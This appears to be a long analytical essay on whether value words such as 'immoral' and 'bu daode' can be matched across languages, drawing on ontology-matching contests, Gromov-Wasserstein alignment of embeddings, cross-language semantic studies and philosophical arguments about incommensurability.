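
Twenty programs entered the 2025 contest. The table gives the best average F-measure for five of its tasks. The F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a program's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that the program finds).

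| Task | Best program | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | Matcha | 0.94 |
| Organising conferences, in English | ALIN | 0.65 |
| Organising conferences, across languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.44 |
| Archaeology, within and across four languages | Agent-OM | 0.33 |
| Product categories, including broader, narrower and overlapping links | MDMapper | 0.09 |

Much of the anatomy result comes from shared vocabulary, since a simple program that linked only identical names scored 0.77. For value words in different languages, the nearest equivalent to matching names is a dictionary lookup, which pairs "immoral" with "bu daode".

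The product-category task most resembles matching value words, because few of its concepts are exact equivalents. For one pair of product lists, the answer key contains 255 equivalent categories and 17,738 overlapping ones. Even when the organisers gave partial credit for nearly correct links, the best average score was only 0.13.

Language models have helped with some tasks. Agent-OM, which Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) describe in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, uses them to find links. It came second on the anatomy task with a score of 0.92 and was the first program to propose any links between the French and Italian archaeology terms. It ran on GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so current models may do better. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei et al. (2026) used language models only to check links that another program was unsure about, and came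 second overall in the biomedical part of the contest.

Good results on published tests may not carry over to new material. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper on comparing formal versions of laws, cites 2024 work by Macilenti and colleagues, who took prompts that had worked on the contest's tasks and tried them on a larger, unpublished mapping. The prompts lost most of their accuracy and failed on links between broader and narrower concepts. Newer systems such as *AgentMap* (2026) search for equivalent, broader and narrower concepts together.

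The answer keys are open to question too. For one version of the conference task, the organisers scored each link by the fraction of people who agreed with it, which leaves the same doubt about whether people were unsure or divided. When the organisers instead counted every link with at least 50 per cent agreement as correct, the score of the program LSMatch rose from 0.57 to 0.66, although its links had not changed. Nobody has yet built such a test for value words. OAEI (2026) lists anatomy, biodiversity, archaeology and defence among the subjects of its latest contest, but not ethics.

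A human expert can improve a program's links, but one who makes too many mistakes can make them worse. The organisers simulated an expert who answers the program's questions about doubtful links. On the conference ontologies, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues found that a perfect expert raised ALIN's score from 0.67 to 0.79, while one who was wrong a fifth of the time lowered it to 0.64. The bilingual students in Hong Kong would have seemed reliable as experts, since almost all of them translated "immoral" as "bu daode". A program that relied on them would have recorded the two words as the same, with a confidence close to 1.

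## Can concepts be matched without shared cases?

Comparing two value words case by case requires a list of acts that both communities understand in the same way, and Easton and Weston may not have one. Structural alignment avoids this problem by matching concepts according to their relations to other concepts within each framework. Similarly, a traveller with two maps of the same city, one in a script she can't read, could match the stations by the distances between them.

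The method needs distances between concepts. Researchers can ask people how alike two concepts are, or calculate the distances from what people write.

### Words as positions in a space

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents how people use a word. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. "Dog" and "cat" get similar lists because people write about feeding, stroking and losing both. The numbers are coordinates for a point in space, and researchers usually measure how close two words are by the angle between the lines from the origin to their points.

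A single number in the list has no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole space changes all the numbers but keeps every distance the same, so comparing the tenth number for "cruel" with the tenth number for a Polish word is pointless. If a researcher already knows some translations, a program can rotate one language's space until those pairs lie as close together as possible, then find the nearest neighbours of other words in the other language. The known pairs serve as anchors, and the researcher assumes that the two words in each pair share a meaning.

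In *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola matched words across languages without anchors. They compared the distances between words in one language with those in another, using a measure called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Facundo Mémoli had described in 2011.

### The best match from distances alone

The formula looks for the matching that distorts the distances least:

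GW = minimum over Γ of Σ L(C(i, k), C′(j, l)) × Γ(i, j) × Γ(k, l)

C(i, k) is the distance between concepts i and k in the first framework, and C′(j, l) is the distance between concepts j and l in the second. L is a penalty for the difference between those two distances, often half the squared difference. Γ is the matching, and Γ(i, j) is the amount of concept i's weight that goes to concept j. The product Γ(i, j) × Γ(k, l) is therefore above zero only if the matching links i to j and also k to l. Σ adds up the results for every combination of i, j, k and l. The researcher sets each concept's weight in advance, usually equally, and Γ has to distribute exactly those amounts.

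Suppose that Easton has the words "rude", "unfair" and "cruel". The villagers place "rude" and "unfair" at a distance of 1, "unfair" and "cruel" at 3, and "rude" and "cruel" at 4. An interpreter knows nothing about Weston's words X, Y and Z except their distances, which are 1 between Y and Z, 3 between X and Y, and 4 between X and Z. There are six ways to pair the words. The cost of each is the sum of the squared differences between Easton's three distances and the corresponding distances in Weston. (The formula divides these costs by 9, because each word has a weight of one third, but their order stays the same.)

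| "Rude" | "Unfair" | "Cruel" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | 0 |
| Y | Z | X | 2 |
| X | Y | Z | 8 |
| Y | X | Z | 14 |
| X | Z | Y | 14 |
| Z | X | Y | 18 |

Only the pairing in the top row reproduces all three distances. The pairing below it swaps "rude" and "unfair", which matches a distance of 3 with one of 4 and a distance of 4 with one of 3, for a total mismatch of 2.

Now suppose that "rude" and "cruel" are only 3 apart, and that X and Z are too. Two matchings then fit the distances perfectly. X must still be "cruel", but either Y or Z could be "rude". Small measurement errors can lead to the wrong matching even without an exact tie. If the interpreter measured 3.6 between X and Y and 3.4 between X and Z, instead of 3 and 4, the matching that swaps "rude" and "unfair" would fit best.

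A perfect match doesn't prove that the words mean the same thing, either. X, Y and Z could be words of praise for kind, fair and polite acts and have the same distances. The formula would then pair "unfair" with "fair". To tell praise from blame, the interpreter would need at least one anchor or would need to observe how people react when somebody uses the word.

The formula must assign all of a concept's weight to concepts in the other framework, so it also cannot report that a concept has no counterpart. It can split the weight among several concepts, which suits words with overlapping meanings. If even the best matching fits poorly, the frameworks probably differ, but someone still has to set the threshold for a poor fit.

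### Translation without a dictionary

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tried the method on embeddings made from Wikipedia. They matched up to 20,000 words per language, as many as a personal computer's memory allowed, and used those matches to align the rest of the vocabulary by rotation. The top-ranked translation was correct for 81.7 per cent of the test words from English to Spanish, 71.9 per cent from English to German and 45.1 per cent from English to Russian. A method that started from 5,000 known translations scored 81.2, 73.6 and 51.7 per cent.

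These were impressive results in 2018 for a program with no dictionary, though language models have since made this method unnecessary for translation. But the different editions of Wikipedia cover much the same topics. On a second set of embeddings, from less similar texts, accuracy fell to 37.6 per cent for Spanish and was only 18.3 per cent for Finnish. Even these scores depended on first adjusting the distances in both languages to the same range. Without that step, the program got 12.5 per cent of the Spanish words right and 6.8 per cent of the Finnish ones.

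The fall from 81.7 to 37.6 per cent for the same two languages suggests that the method partly measures whether people write about the same things, though differences in the embeddings and test dictionaries may also have contributed. If one community's newspapers discuss corruption every day and another's discuss etiquette, the two could therefore seem to have different concepts of wrongdoing even if their concepts are the same.

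The researchers also measured the distance between whole languages by how much mismatch remained in the best matching. For the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, Chinese was the furthest from all the others. The method is least reliable for distant languages, where an interpreter would want the most help.

### Matching 93 colours

Colours are a cleaner test than words because researchers can control what people compare. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. The participants had rated pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs using web colour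 codes. They also calculated distances between the colours in RGB and LAB, two standard numerical colour systems.

They then removed the labels and used the formula to match the colours by their distances. About 1 per cent of the matches would be right by chance. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with those of people with typical colour vision.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
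|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

To calculate the correlations, the researchers had to know which colour was which. LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but did worse without the labels. Two systems can have a correlation of 0.7 because both separate reds from blues, even if they arrange the individual reds quite differently. Researchers who report correlations of this size between two languages have therefore not shown that any particular word is matched to the right word in the other language.

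GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of text by people with typical colour vision, so its success does not mean that two isolated communities would match as well. The results for colour-blind participants suggest that a poor match can also mislead. People with red-green colour blindness talk about ripe tomatoes and traffic lights with everyone else, yet their ratings matched so poorly that a researcher with only the ratings might conclude that they lacked most of the colour concepts.

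### Do two minds need the same dimensions?

*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) argues that similarity of meaning is no easier to explain than sameness of meaning. It criticizes the philosopher Paul Churchland, who, like Gärdenfors, locates concepts in a space of features. On his view, two people's concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space. The paper objects that the spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same, and whether one person's dimension of "animacy" means the same as another's is the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer.

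Fodor and Lepore first made this argument in 1992. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that nobody needs to compare the dimensions. A researcher can measure the distances between points within each system and check whether the two sets of distances correlate, even if the systems have different dimensions or different numbers of them.

To demonstrate this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small neural networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. For each network, they measured the distance between its internal responses to every pair of samples. These distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks that used the same code, and at more than 0.8 across three of the four codes. The correlations were somewhat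 lower for the fourth code, which identified samples only by serial number.

In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 internal units had nearly the same distances as each other if they used the same code (an average correlation of 0.93). The correlation was only about 0.3 between networks that received light readings and networks that received serial numbers. The researchers attributed this mostly to shorter training. Townsend (2023) extended the method to networks that recognise faces and found that the relations between categories can vary between networks.

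Laakso and Cottrell's networks had all learned to sort the same samples into the same five categories, so they resembled communities that already agree on what their words apply to. Laakso and Cottrell also knew which sample had caused which response, so their comparison still relied on shared cases. The Gromov-Wasserstein formula is a fuller answer to the objection because it needs neither shared dimensions nor shared cases.

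Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, because Laakso and Cottrell had compared the activity of artificial neurons, and similar activity doesn't guarantee similar meaning. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues support a related worry by showing that comparing distances in brains and neural networks can mislead researchers about how the two work. This problem is less serious when the distances come from people's own judgments about concepts, as they could for value words.

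Their other example is harder to dismiss. Two people rate rocks the same on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light, but one of them also thinks that rocks are alive, more so than turtles. Fodor and Lepore ask whether the two people have similar concepts of a rock, and doubt that the notion of a space answers this. The distances between concepts would show the disagreement if the list included turtles, because the person who thinks rocks are alive would place them closer to living things. If the list included only bricks and pillows, the two concepts of a rock would look the same. How similar two concepts are therefore depends on which other concepts are included in the comparison.

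Fodor and Lepore also deny that similarity could replace sameness in a theory of translation. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it would be false to call a comatose man dead. Similarity doesn't carry over reliably from words to sentences either. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat is not like an explosion. A translator who replaced each word with a similar one could end up far from the original.

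This is a good argument against treating a similarity score as a translation. An interpreter in the market can use a near-equivalent and add an explanation, but a judge deciding whether an act was "torture" needs to know exactly where the near-equivalent differs from the original. The score is still useful evidence about which words to examine. But researchers also have to choose how to calculate it, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, there are now a great many competing measures of similarity between neural systems and no agreed principles behind them.

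### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

Several large studies have used distances between words to measure how closely languages agree on word meanings. They start from dictionary translations and check how well each pair fits, so they don't have to find new matches.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each word, they found the 100 nearest neighbours and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were as close to the word's translation. The nearest neighbours of "beautiful" in English include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. In French, the similarities of "multicolore", "aimer" and "fin" to "beau" are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. They correlated the two sets of similarities, repeated the procedure from French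 to English and averaged the results.

Number words, words for times such as "week", and common kinship terms had the highest scores, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Sad" scored 0.32, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. Two English embeddings built from different bodies of text averaged 0.53 when compared with each other, so a score of 0.4 between languages is fairly high.

Concrete words did not align better than abstract ones, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that internal organisation matters more. For example, gender and generation largely determine how "daughter" relates to "mother" and "son", which limits how much those relations can vary. If they are right, value words that belong to an organised system, such as a legal code's named degrees of an offence, may align better than a loose word like "unfair".

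Their scores are only a rough guide to individual words. Across 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, the scores correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were, so they explained about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. For 192 Japanese and English pairs, the correlation was 0.29. The Dutch and English correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers averaged the words in each subject area, such as animals or emotions. A low score for "unfair" in some language would be a reason to investigate the word, but not enough to reject the dictionary's translation.

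### Do abstract words vary more?

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues reached a different conclusion about abstract words in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023). They sorted 10,000 words into ten levels from most abstract to most concrete and used Google Translate to find equivalents in 35 languages. They then compared the distances between all the words at each level. These distances were more similar across languages at the more concrete levels, and the correlation between concreteness and similarity was 0.82. This figure is based on only ten averages, so it describes a trend across levels and would be a poor basis for predicting how well a single abstract word aligns.

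Machine translation could have produced the result if it handles abstract words worse than concrete ones. Lewis and colleagues therefore also analysed 38,500 essays written in English by learners with 35 native languages, which let them compare the same English words across groups without translation. The correlation with concreteness was almost as high, at 0.78.

Lewis and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Thompson and colleagues to the choice of words and comparisons. Thompson and colleagues used words from 21 subject areas and compared each only with its close neighbours in meaning, while Lewis and colleagues sampled the vocabulary more broadly and also compared words with distant meanings. This matters because relations between words were more similar across languages within a cluster of related words than between clusters. The gap was consistent but small, averaging about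 0.04 in the Wikipedia data and 0.06 in the essays on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

If value words follow this pattern, comparing only moral vocabulary will make two frameworks look more alike than they are. A researcher who compared only words for vices, for example, could miss that "bu daode" is close to the word for "uncultured" and far from violent crime.

### The choice of anchors

The clearest evidence that agreement depends on the comparison comes from Fu, Chu and colleagues' *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026). They described about a thousand concepts in 53 languages by each concept's distances to a set of anchor words, then measured how well the descriptions agreed between languages. They repeated this with four sets of anchors, using the same embeddings each time.

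Their preferred set represented 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to the processing of meaning: colour, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch, movement, time, space, number, thought, emotion and social life. The paper reports average agreement as Fisher z values, which are correlations rescaled to make them easier to average. The last column of the table converts these back into ordinary correlations.

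| Anchors | Agreement (Fisher z) | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 dimensions | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| The whole vocabulary | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100 common feature words | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Each word's 100 nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Averaging several anchor words into one dimension removes some noise, which could have raised the score for the 13 dimensions. To check this, Fu and colleagues grouped 100 random words into 13 artificial dimensions and repeated this 10,000 times. Only about one in 200 of these random sets did as well, so the choice of dimensions mattered too.

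The same words in the same languages thus agree moderately or rather poorly, depending on the anchors. The choice of acts similarly affected the overlap between "immoral" and "bu daode". Neither kind of comparison yields a single correct figure for how much two languages share. A researcher can only report how much they share in certain respects, as Fodor and Lepore would have predicted.

Fu and colleagues also asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on the 13 dimensions. About 66 per cent of the variation in how similarly people rated the concepts reflected a pattern common to everyone, and only about 4 per cent was specific to particular languages. A speaker's language therefore seems to matter little for basic vocabulary. But the dimensions were drawn from brain research because they are important to people everywhere, so ratings on them may miss differences that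 other dimensions would show.

### What the studies imply for value words

None of these studies set out to test value words. Thompson and colleagues discuss "beautiful" and "sad", but not "unfair" or "immoral". Lewis and colleagues mention "injustice" and "democracy" as examples of abstract subjects, but report their results for groups of words. Fu and colleagues' participants rated 207 concepts from the Swadesh list, a collection of basic vocabulary. Its standard version includes "good" and "bad" but no thick value words such as "cruel" or "honourable", and none of the study's 13 dimensions is specifically moral. The result for abstract words gives some reason to expect value words to align worse than average. Thompson and colleagues published a score for each of their 1,010 meanings, so a researcher could start by looking up the value words among them.

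A better test would use anchors that bear on morality. A program could measure how close "immoral" is to the English words for killing, stealing, spitting and littering, and how close "bu daode" is to the Chinese ones. Judging by the acts that people list, "immoral" should be closer to killing and "bu daode" closer to spitting. Translators can probably agree on words for these acts more easily than on words for vices. However, Fu and colleagues warn that even their dictionary translations of everyday words have not been thoroughly checked by native speakers. For example, many languages have different words for the air people breathe and the air birds fly through.

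Embeddings have two drawbacks for this purpose. They record which words people use in similar contexts, not what a word applies to. "The tax is unfair" and "the tax is not unfair" both put "tax" near "unfair". Each language also usually has one embedding, so an embedding made from all Chinese text would blend the Hong Kong and Beijing uses of "bu daode" and might describe neither accurately.

Researchers could avoid both problems by asking people directly how similar the words are, as in the colour experiment. A group of villagers could rate all 190 pairs from a list of 20 value words in an afternoon, though the 93 colours had 4,278 pairs and so gave the formula much more data. The instructions should also specify the basis for comparison. If people in Easton compare "rude" and "cruel" by how much harm the acts do, and people in Weston by how ashamed the offender should be, the formula will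 match distances that measure different things. The researchers should also repeat the task with a different basis for comparison to see whether the words still match in the same way.

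## Are some value concepts impossible to translate?

A program that matches concepts will usually pair "unfair" with something in another language, even if the match is poor. Some philosophers argue that certain concepts have no real match, because the frameworks they belong to are incommensurable. Thomas Kuhn argued this for scientific theories, Alasdair MacIntyre for concepts of justice and Henry Rosemont for early Confucian texts. Donald Davidson replied that nobody could recognise a wholly untranslatable framework as a framework. John McDowell and Bernard Williams asked instead whether an outsider can predict how insiders will apply a thick word to new cases.

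### Two meanings of "incommensurable"

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, so the two have no common measure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes two groups of ideas that philosophers have since used the word for. Conceptual frameworks are incommensurable if they share too few concepts for people to understand or assess one in the other's terms. Values are incommensurable if no single unit measures both, which may be true of pleasure and fairness.

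The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed equally as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. This person understands both careers and has words for everything that matters about them, so the difficulty of comparing them has nothing to do with translation.

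Either kind of incommensurability can occur without the other. The people of Easton might be unable to rank fairness against mercy even if they all use both words the same way. Or Easton and Weston might lack common terms even if each village ranks its own values easily. Only the lack of common terms matters here.

The geometrical comparison also suggests that incommensurable frameworks may still be comparable. The diagonal of a square is visibly longer than its side, and the fraction 99/70 gives the ratio of their lengths to within one part in ten thousand.

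### Learning a language without translating it

The historian of science Kuhn kept finding passages in old texts that seemed absurd. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he explains that he had often misread them. For example, the word translated as "motion" in Aristotle covers every change from one state to another, including growth, not just changes of place. A reader who assumes the modern meaning will think Aristotle made foolish mistakes about moving objects.

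His argument starts from how people learn such words. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from laws that contain several of the new words, rather than from definitions. A student who first meets "force equals mass times acceleration" learns both what "mass" means and how objects behave. Because the words depend on each other, a change in the use of one normally changes the others, and nobody can move a single word into a different theory and keep its meaning.

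Theories can also sort the same things in conflicting ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet and the earth as something else, while Copernicus's did the reverse. The Copernican sentence "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the sun is itself a planet. Ptolemy's followers could not fix this by adding the Copernican word "planet" to their vocabulary. Kuhn held that two natural kinds can share members only if one includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". The two kinds called "planet" share some members, but neither includes the other, so a speaker has to keep the two vocabularies apart.

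Kuhn thought that with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can understand anything that people say in another, including the older theory. But they do it by learning the other language as a child would, and once bilingual they may still be unable to translate. He defined translation narrowly, as using a manual to replace each phrase with another that always preserves truth. He also thought that translation fails only in places, since most words in an old text mean what they mean today.

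Only part of this argument carries over to value words. The rule against overlapping kinds hardly applies to them, because one act can be cruel, dishonest and illegal, and none of these categories includes the others. Chinese speakers list spitting as both "bu daode" and "bu wenming". An English speaker can therefore borrow the Turkish "namus" and still keep "honour". The rule fits legal categories better, since a court can't convict someone of both murder and manslaughter for a single killing. But people do seem to learn value words in groups. It would be hard to explain what counts as an insult in a culture of honour to someone with no idea of honour or shame.

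### Concepts that belong to a tradition

MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that a concept of justice makes sense only within a tradition of thought and practice. For Aristotle, justice means giving people what they deserve for their contribution to the common life of a city. Many modern liberals think it means protecting each person's rights, whatever that person believes a good life is. Someone who thinks that a society has no agreed purpose has no standard for judging what people deserve in Aristotle's sense, and will mean something else by the word "deserve".

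He also gave the example of a town in the north of Ireland. Its Irish name, Doire Columcille, means "Saint Columba's oak grove" and presents the town as a continuation of the saint's foundation. The English name, Londonderry, commemorates the seventeenth-century settlers from London. Although both names apply to the same place, MacIntyre denied that either translates the other, because choosing one takes a side on whose town it is.

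Only people who know both languages from the inside can discover such a failure. *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant* (Chopra, 2016) quotes MacIntyre's description of someone who belongs fully to two linguistic communities and speaks one language to older relatives and villagers and the other to people from the outside world. MacIntyre thought relativism was a natural response to this situation. The bilingual students in Hong Kong who matched "immoral" with "bu daode" were in a similar position, but the researchers asked them only for a translation and not about what it left out.

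MacIntyre thought people could argue rationally across traditions that cannot be translated into each other. Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, sets out two conditions under which a person can rationally move from one such tradition to another. The new tradition must offer solutions to problems that followers of the old one recognised but could not solve, and it must offer an explanation of why the old one failed where it did. People can judge this by the standards they already hold, once they have learned the rival tradition's language.

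In the 1980s, Rosemont, a philosopher and translator of Confucius, made a similar argument about early China. He pointed out that classical Chinese has no word for "moral", or for "rights", "autonomy", "choice" or "ought", which modern Western philosophers use to explain what morality is. The early Confucian texts have a different group of connected terms, including "li", or ritual propriety, which covers funerals, greetings and table manners as well as duties to one's parents. Rosemont concluded that these texts contain no separate concept of the moral.

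This is a stronger argument than pointing to a single missing word, as Wierzbicka's critics took her to be doing with "fair", because the words speakers would need to describe the idea are missing too. The argument still depends on a small body of surviving texts, whose writers may have drawn distinctions they had no reason to write down. The modern Chinese lists of immoral and uncultured acts, which largely overlap, fit Rosemont's reading but can't confirm it, because they date from more than two thousand years after those texts.

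### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that we cannot make sense of people whose concepts are radically different from our own. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into each other, so people with a different scheme would have to speak a language we can't translate. He first considers a language we could translate no significant part of, and then one we could translate only partly.

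If we can't translate any of a supposed language, we need some other reason to call it a language. One suggestion is that a language organises the world or our experience. But nobody can organise a closet without arranging the shirts and shoes in it. A language that organises experience must likewise pick out particular things, and Davidson thinks these would have to be much like the things we pick out. We could then translate a good deal of the language.

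The other suggestion is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits the evidence. In Davidson's view, a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so a foreign scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He objects that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. The best account of truth he knows, by the logician Alfred Tarski, requires statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", and we have to translate the German sentence to write one. If he is right, we can't make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

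Davidson's argument about partial failure starts from the problem that we can't tell what people mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. He proposes that we start by assuming they are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Suppose you see a ketch sail past and your friend admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast in a different position. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is or may use "yawl" for both kinds of boat. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. But when people think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to say that the difference lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts.

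He also notes that people who believe in untranslatable schemes describe them in plain English. Benjamin Lee Whorf did this with Hopi, which he said could not be "calibrated" with English, and Kuhn did it with old science. Cooper reports that the philosopher John Haldane made the same complaint about MacIntyre. Haldane argued that if a foreign language is about recognisably the same things as ours, the two are not incommensurable, and if nothing in it matches, we have no reason to think its speakers are saying anything.

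### Answers to Davidson

None of these philosophers' arguments depends on translation failing completely. Davidson accepts that one language may have words that apply to a set of things for which another language has no expression. He says we can understand a local breakdown like this because we can translate most of what surrounds it. The failures Kuhn describes are also local. So is the problem in the market, where the people of Easton and Weston agree about bread, children and who arrived first, but differ over one word.

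Davidson's conclusion about partial failure shows at most that we may describe the local gap as a difference in belief or as a difference in concepts. Whichever description is right, an interpreter still has no word that applies to the same acts.

Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, answers the objection that Kuhn uses English to describe what he says English can't express. Sankey distinguishes translation, which relates two languages, from understanding, which relates a person to a language. Children understand their first language without having another to translate it into, and bilinguals don't need to translate in their heads. A historian can therefore learn an old term directly and then discuss it in modern English, even if modern English has no expression with the same meaning.

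Sankey qualifies the claim of untranslatability in two ways. First, a phrase can translate a single word exactly, as Wierzbicka's paraphrase of "fair" is meant to do, so a word is not untranslatable just because another language has no single word for it. Second, speakers can add words to a natural language without limit, so anything can be translated into a language that can borrow the words it lacks. A word can therefore be untranslatable only into a particular vocabulary as it stands.

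Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, accepts the principle of charity but denies that it guarantees successful interpretation. Someone who does not know the rules of cricket can't observe what a fan observes at a match, and so can't pair the fan's true remarks with true remarks of their own. This person has failed to interpret the fan, rather than wrongly deciding that the fan is mistaken about everything, and will need to learn the game.

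Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, gives Gopal Sreenivasan's example of an invented value word. A tribe believes that it is superior to everyone else and calls certain people "plonk". If somebody is plonk, their interests count for no more than an animal's. An outsider can learn how the tribe uses the word and still think that nobody is plonk. She then understands many sentences that the tribe accepts and she rejects, so her understanding can't consist in matching sentences they think true with sentences she thinks true. This is a good objection to matching sentences one at a time. It is weaker against Davidson, who allows an interpreter to attribute errors that she can explain, because a tribe's belief in its own superiority is easy to explain.

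Charity may also fail to produce the agreement people need to settle a moral dispute. Jeffrey Stout used Davidson's argument against MacIntyre, reasoning that people who can translate each other's languages must share enough beliefs to argue about morality. Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, replies that the shared beliefs may be too general to help. For example, two people can agree that one may not do evil to promote good. One of them condemns a terrorist attack on these grounds, and the other answers that killing people who passively support a tyrant is not evil. To settle this, they would need to share more specific principles or a trained sense of how to apply the general one, and general agreement about the world does not ensure either.

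### Predicting the next case

In 1981 McDowell argued that an outsider who learns only a neutral description of the acts under a thick word, such as "cruel", will not be able to predict its use. He accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some ordinary fact, such as who did what to whom. But he points out that cruel acts need not share any feature that can be stated in ordinary factual terms. However long a list of cruel acts we describe in such terms, there may be no way to group just those acts together without using the idea of cruelty. Philosophers call such acts "shapeless" at the level of plain fact, and an outsider who had only the list would not know how to continue it.

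The word "murder" covers very different acts. In *MacIntyre and Kovesi on the Nature of Moral Concepts*, Ewin and Tapper list shooting, starving, drowning, strangling with fishing line and stabbing with an icicle, and observe that the list has to end with "and so on". A murderer could not escape conviction by inventing a method that nobody had listed. They are explaining the work of the philosopher Julius Kovesi, who thought that the point of having the concept unites the cases. Kovesi made up the word "savingdeceit" for tricking a maniac to save an innocent person. It covers telling the maniac a falsehood, dressing the victim as an old woman and pushing a wardrobe in front of the door to the victim's hiding place. These acts look nothing alike, but anyone who knows the point of the word can think of more.

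Kovesi's example also suggests a limit to McDowell's argument. One sentence was enough to explain the point of "savingdeceit". If an interpreter can explain the point of a foreign value word as briefly, an outsider may be able to apply the word after a short lesson.

Philosophers often take McDowell to mean that outsiders must share the insiders' values or feelings. Koons reads him this way and objects that the shapelessness of cruel acts shows only that an outsider needs the concept of cruelty, not that they need any particular emotion. Machines with nothing physical in common might all have beliefs, for example, yet we don't need a special feeling to apply the word "belief". He also points to people who understand moral concepts without caring about them. The murderer Robert Harris knew what he was doing was wrong, and successful con artists understand their victims' feelings very well.

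These objections are convincing against the strong claim, but McDowell does not make that claim in the passage Koons quotes. He says there that an outsider need not share the community's admiration, but he doubts that someone could predict new cases without even trying to make sense of that admiration. Williams similarly thought that a sympathetic observer can learn to anticipate how people use a thick word without holding their values, but not while entirely ignoring what they care about. Con artists and Harris are poor counterexamples to this weaker claim, since they grew up among the people whose concepts they learned.

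The study by Buchtel and colleagues suggests that some value words are at most partly shapeless, since an outsider with its ratings of harm and incivility could make good guesses about which acts people would call "immoral" or "bu daode". But "harmful" and "uncivilised" are value words too, so the study doesn't show that an outsider could do the same with plain facts alone. It also used well-known wrongs, and shapelessness should cause the most trouble with unusual ones.

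### Which arguments affect a graded mapping?

Most of these arguments are against the possibility of exact translation. Sankey says explicitly that incommensurability rules out only exact translation and leaves approximate translation possible. A mapping that uses degrees and allows relations such as "overlapping" therefore avoids some of these arguments, though not all.

| Argument | Against one-to-one equivalence | Against a graded mapping |
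|---|---|---|
| Two vocabularies sort the same things differently (Kuhn) | Yes | No, if it records the relation as "overlapping" |
| Concepts carry the commitments of a tradition (MacIntyre) | Yes | Yes, if it uses only what the words apply to |
| A whole group of related words is missing (Rosemont) | Yes | No, if it can answer "no counterpart" |
| We could not recognise a wholly untranslatable scheme (Davidson) | No | No, it makes some mapping more likely |
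| Nothing forces us to separate concepts from beliefs (Davidson) | No | Yes, if it claims to separate them |
| Neutral descriptions do not reveal how to go on (McDowell, Williams) | No | Yes, when it has to predict new cases |

Ptolemy's followers counted seven planets: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus counted six, leaving out the sun and the moon and adding the earth. Five bodies are on both lists and eight are on at least one, so the degree of overlap is 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63. This is roughly the figure for "immoral" and "bu daode" across all 26 acts. The scores also show which three bodies cause the mismatch, but they don't show that "Planets orbit the sun" is nonsense in Ptolemy's vocabulary.

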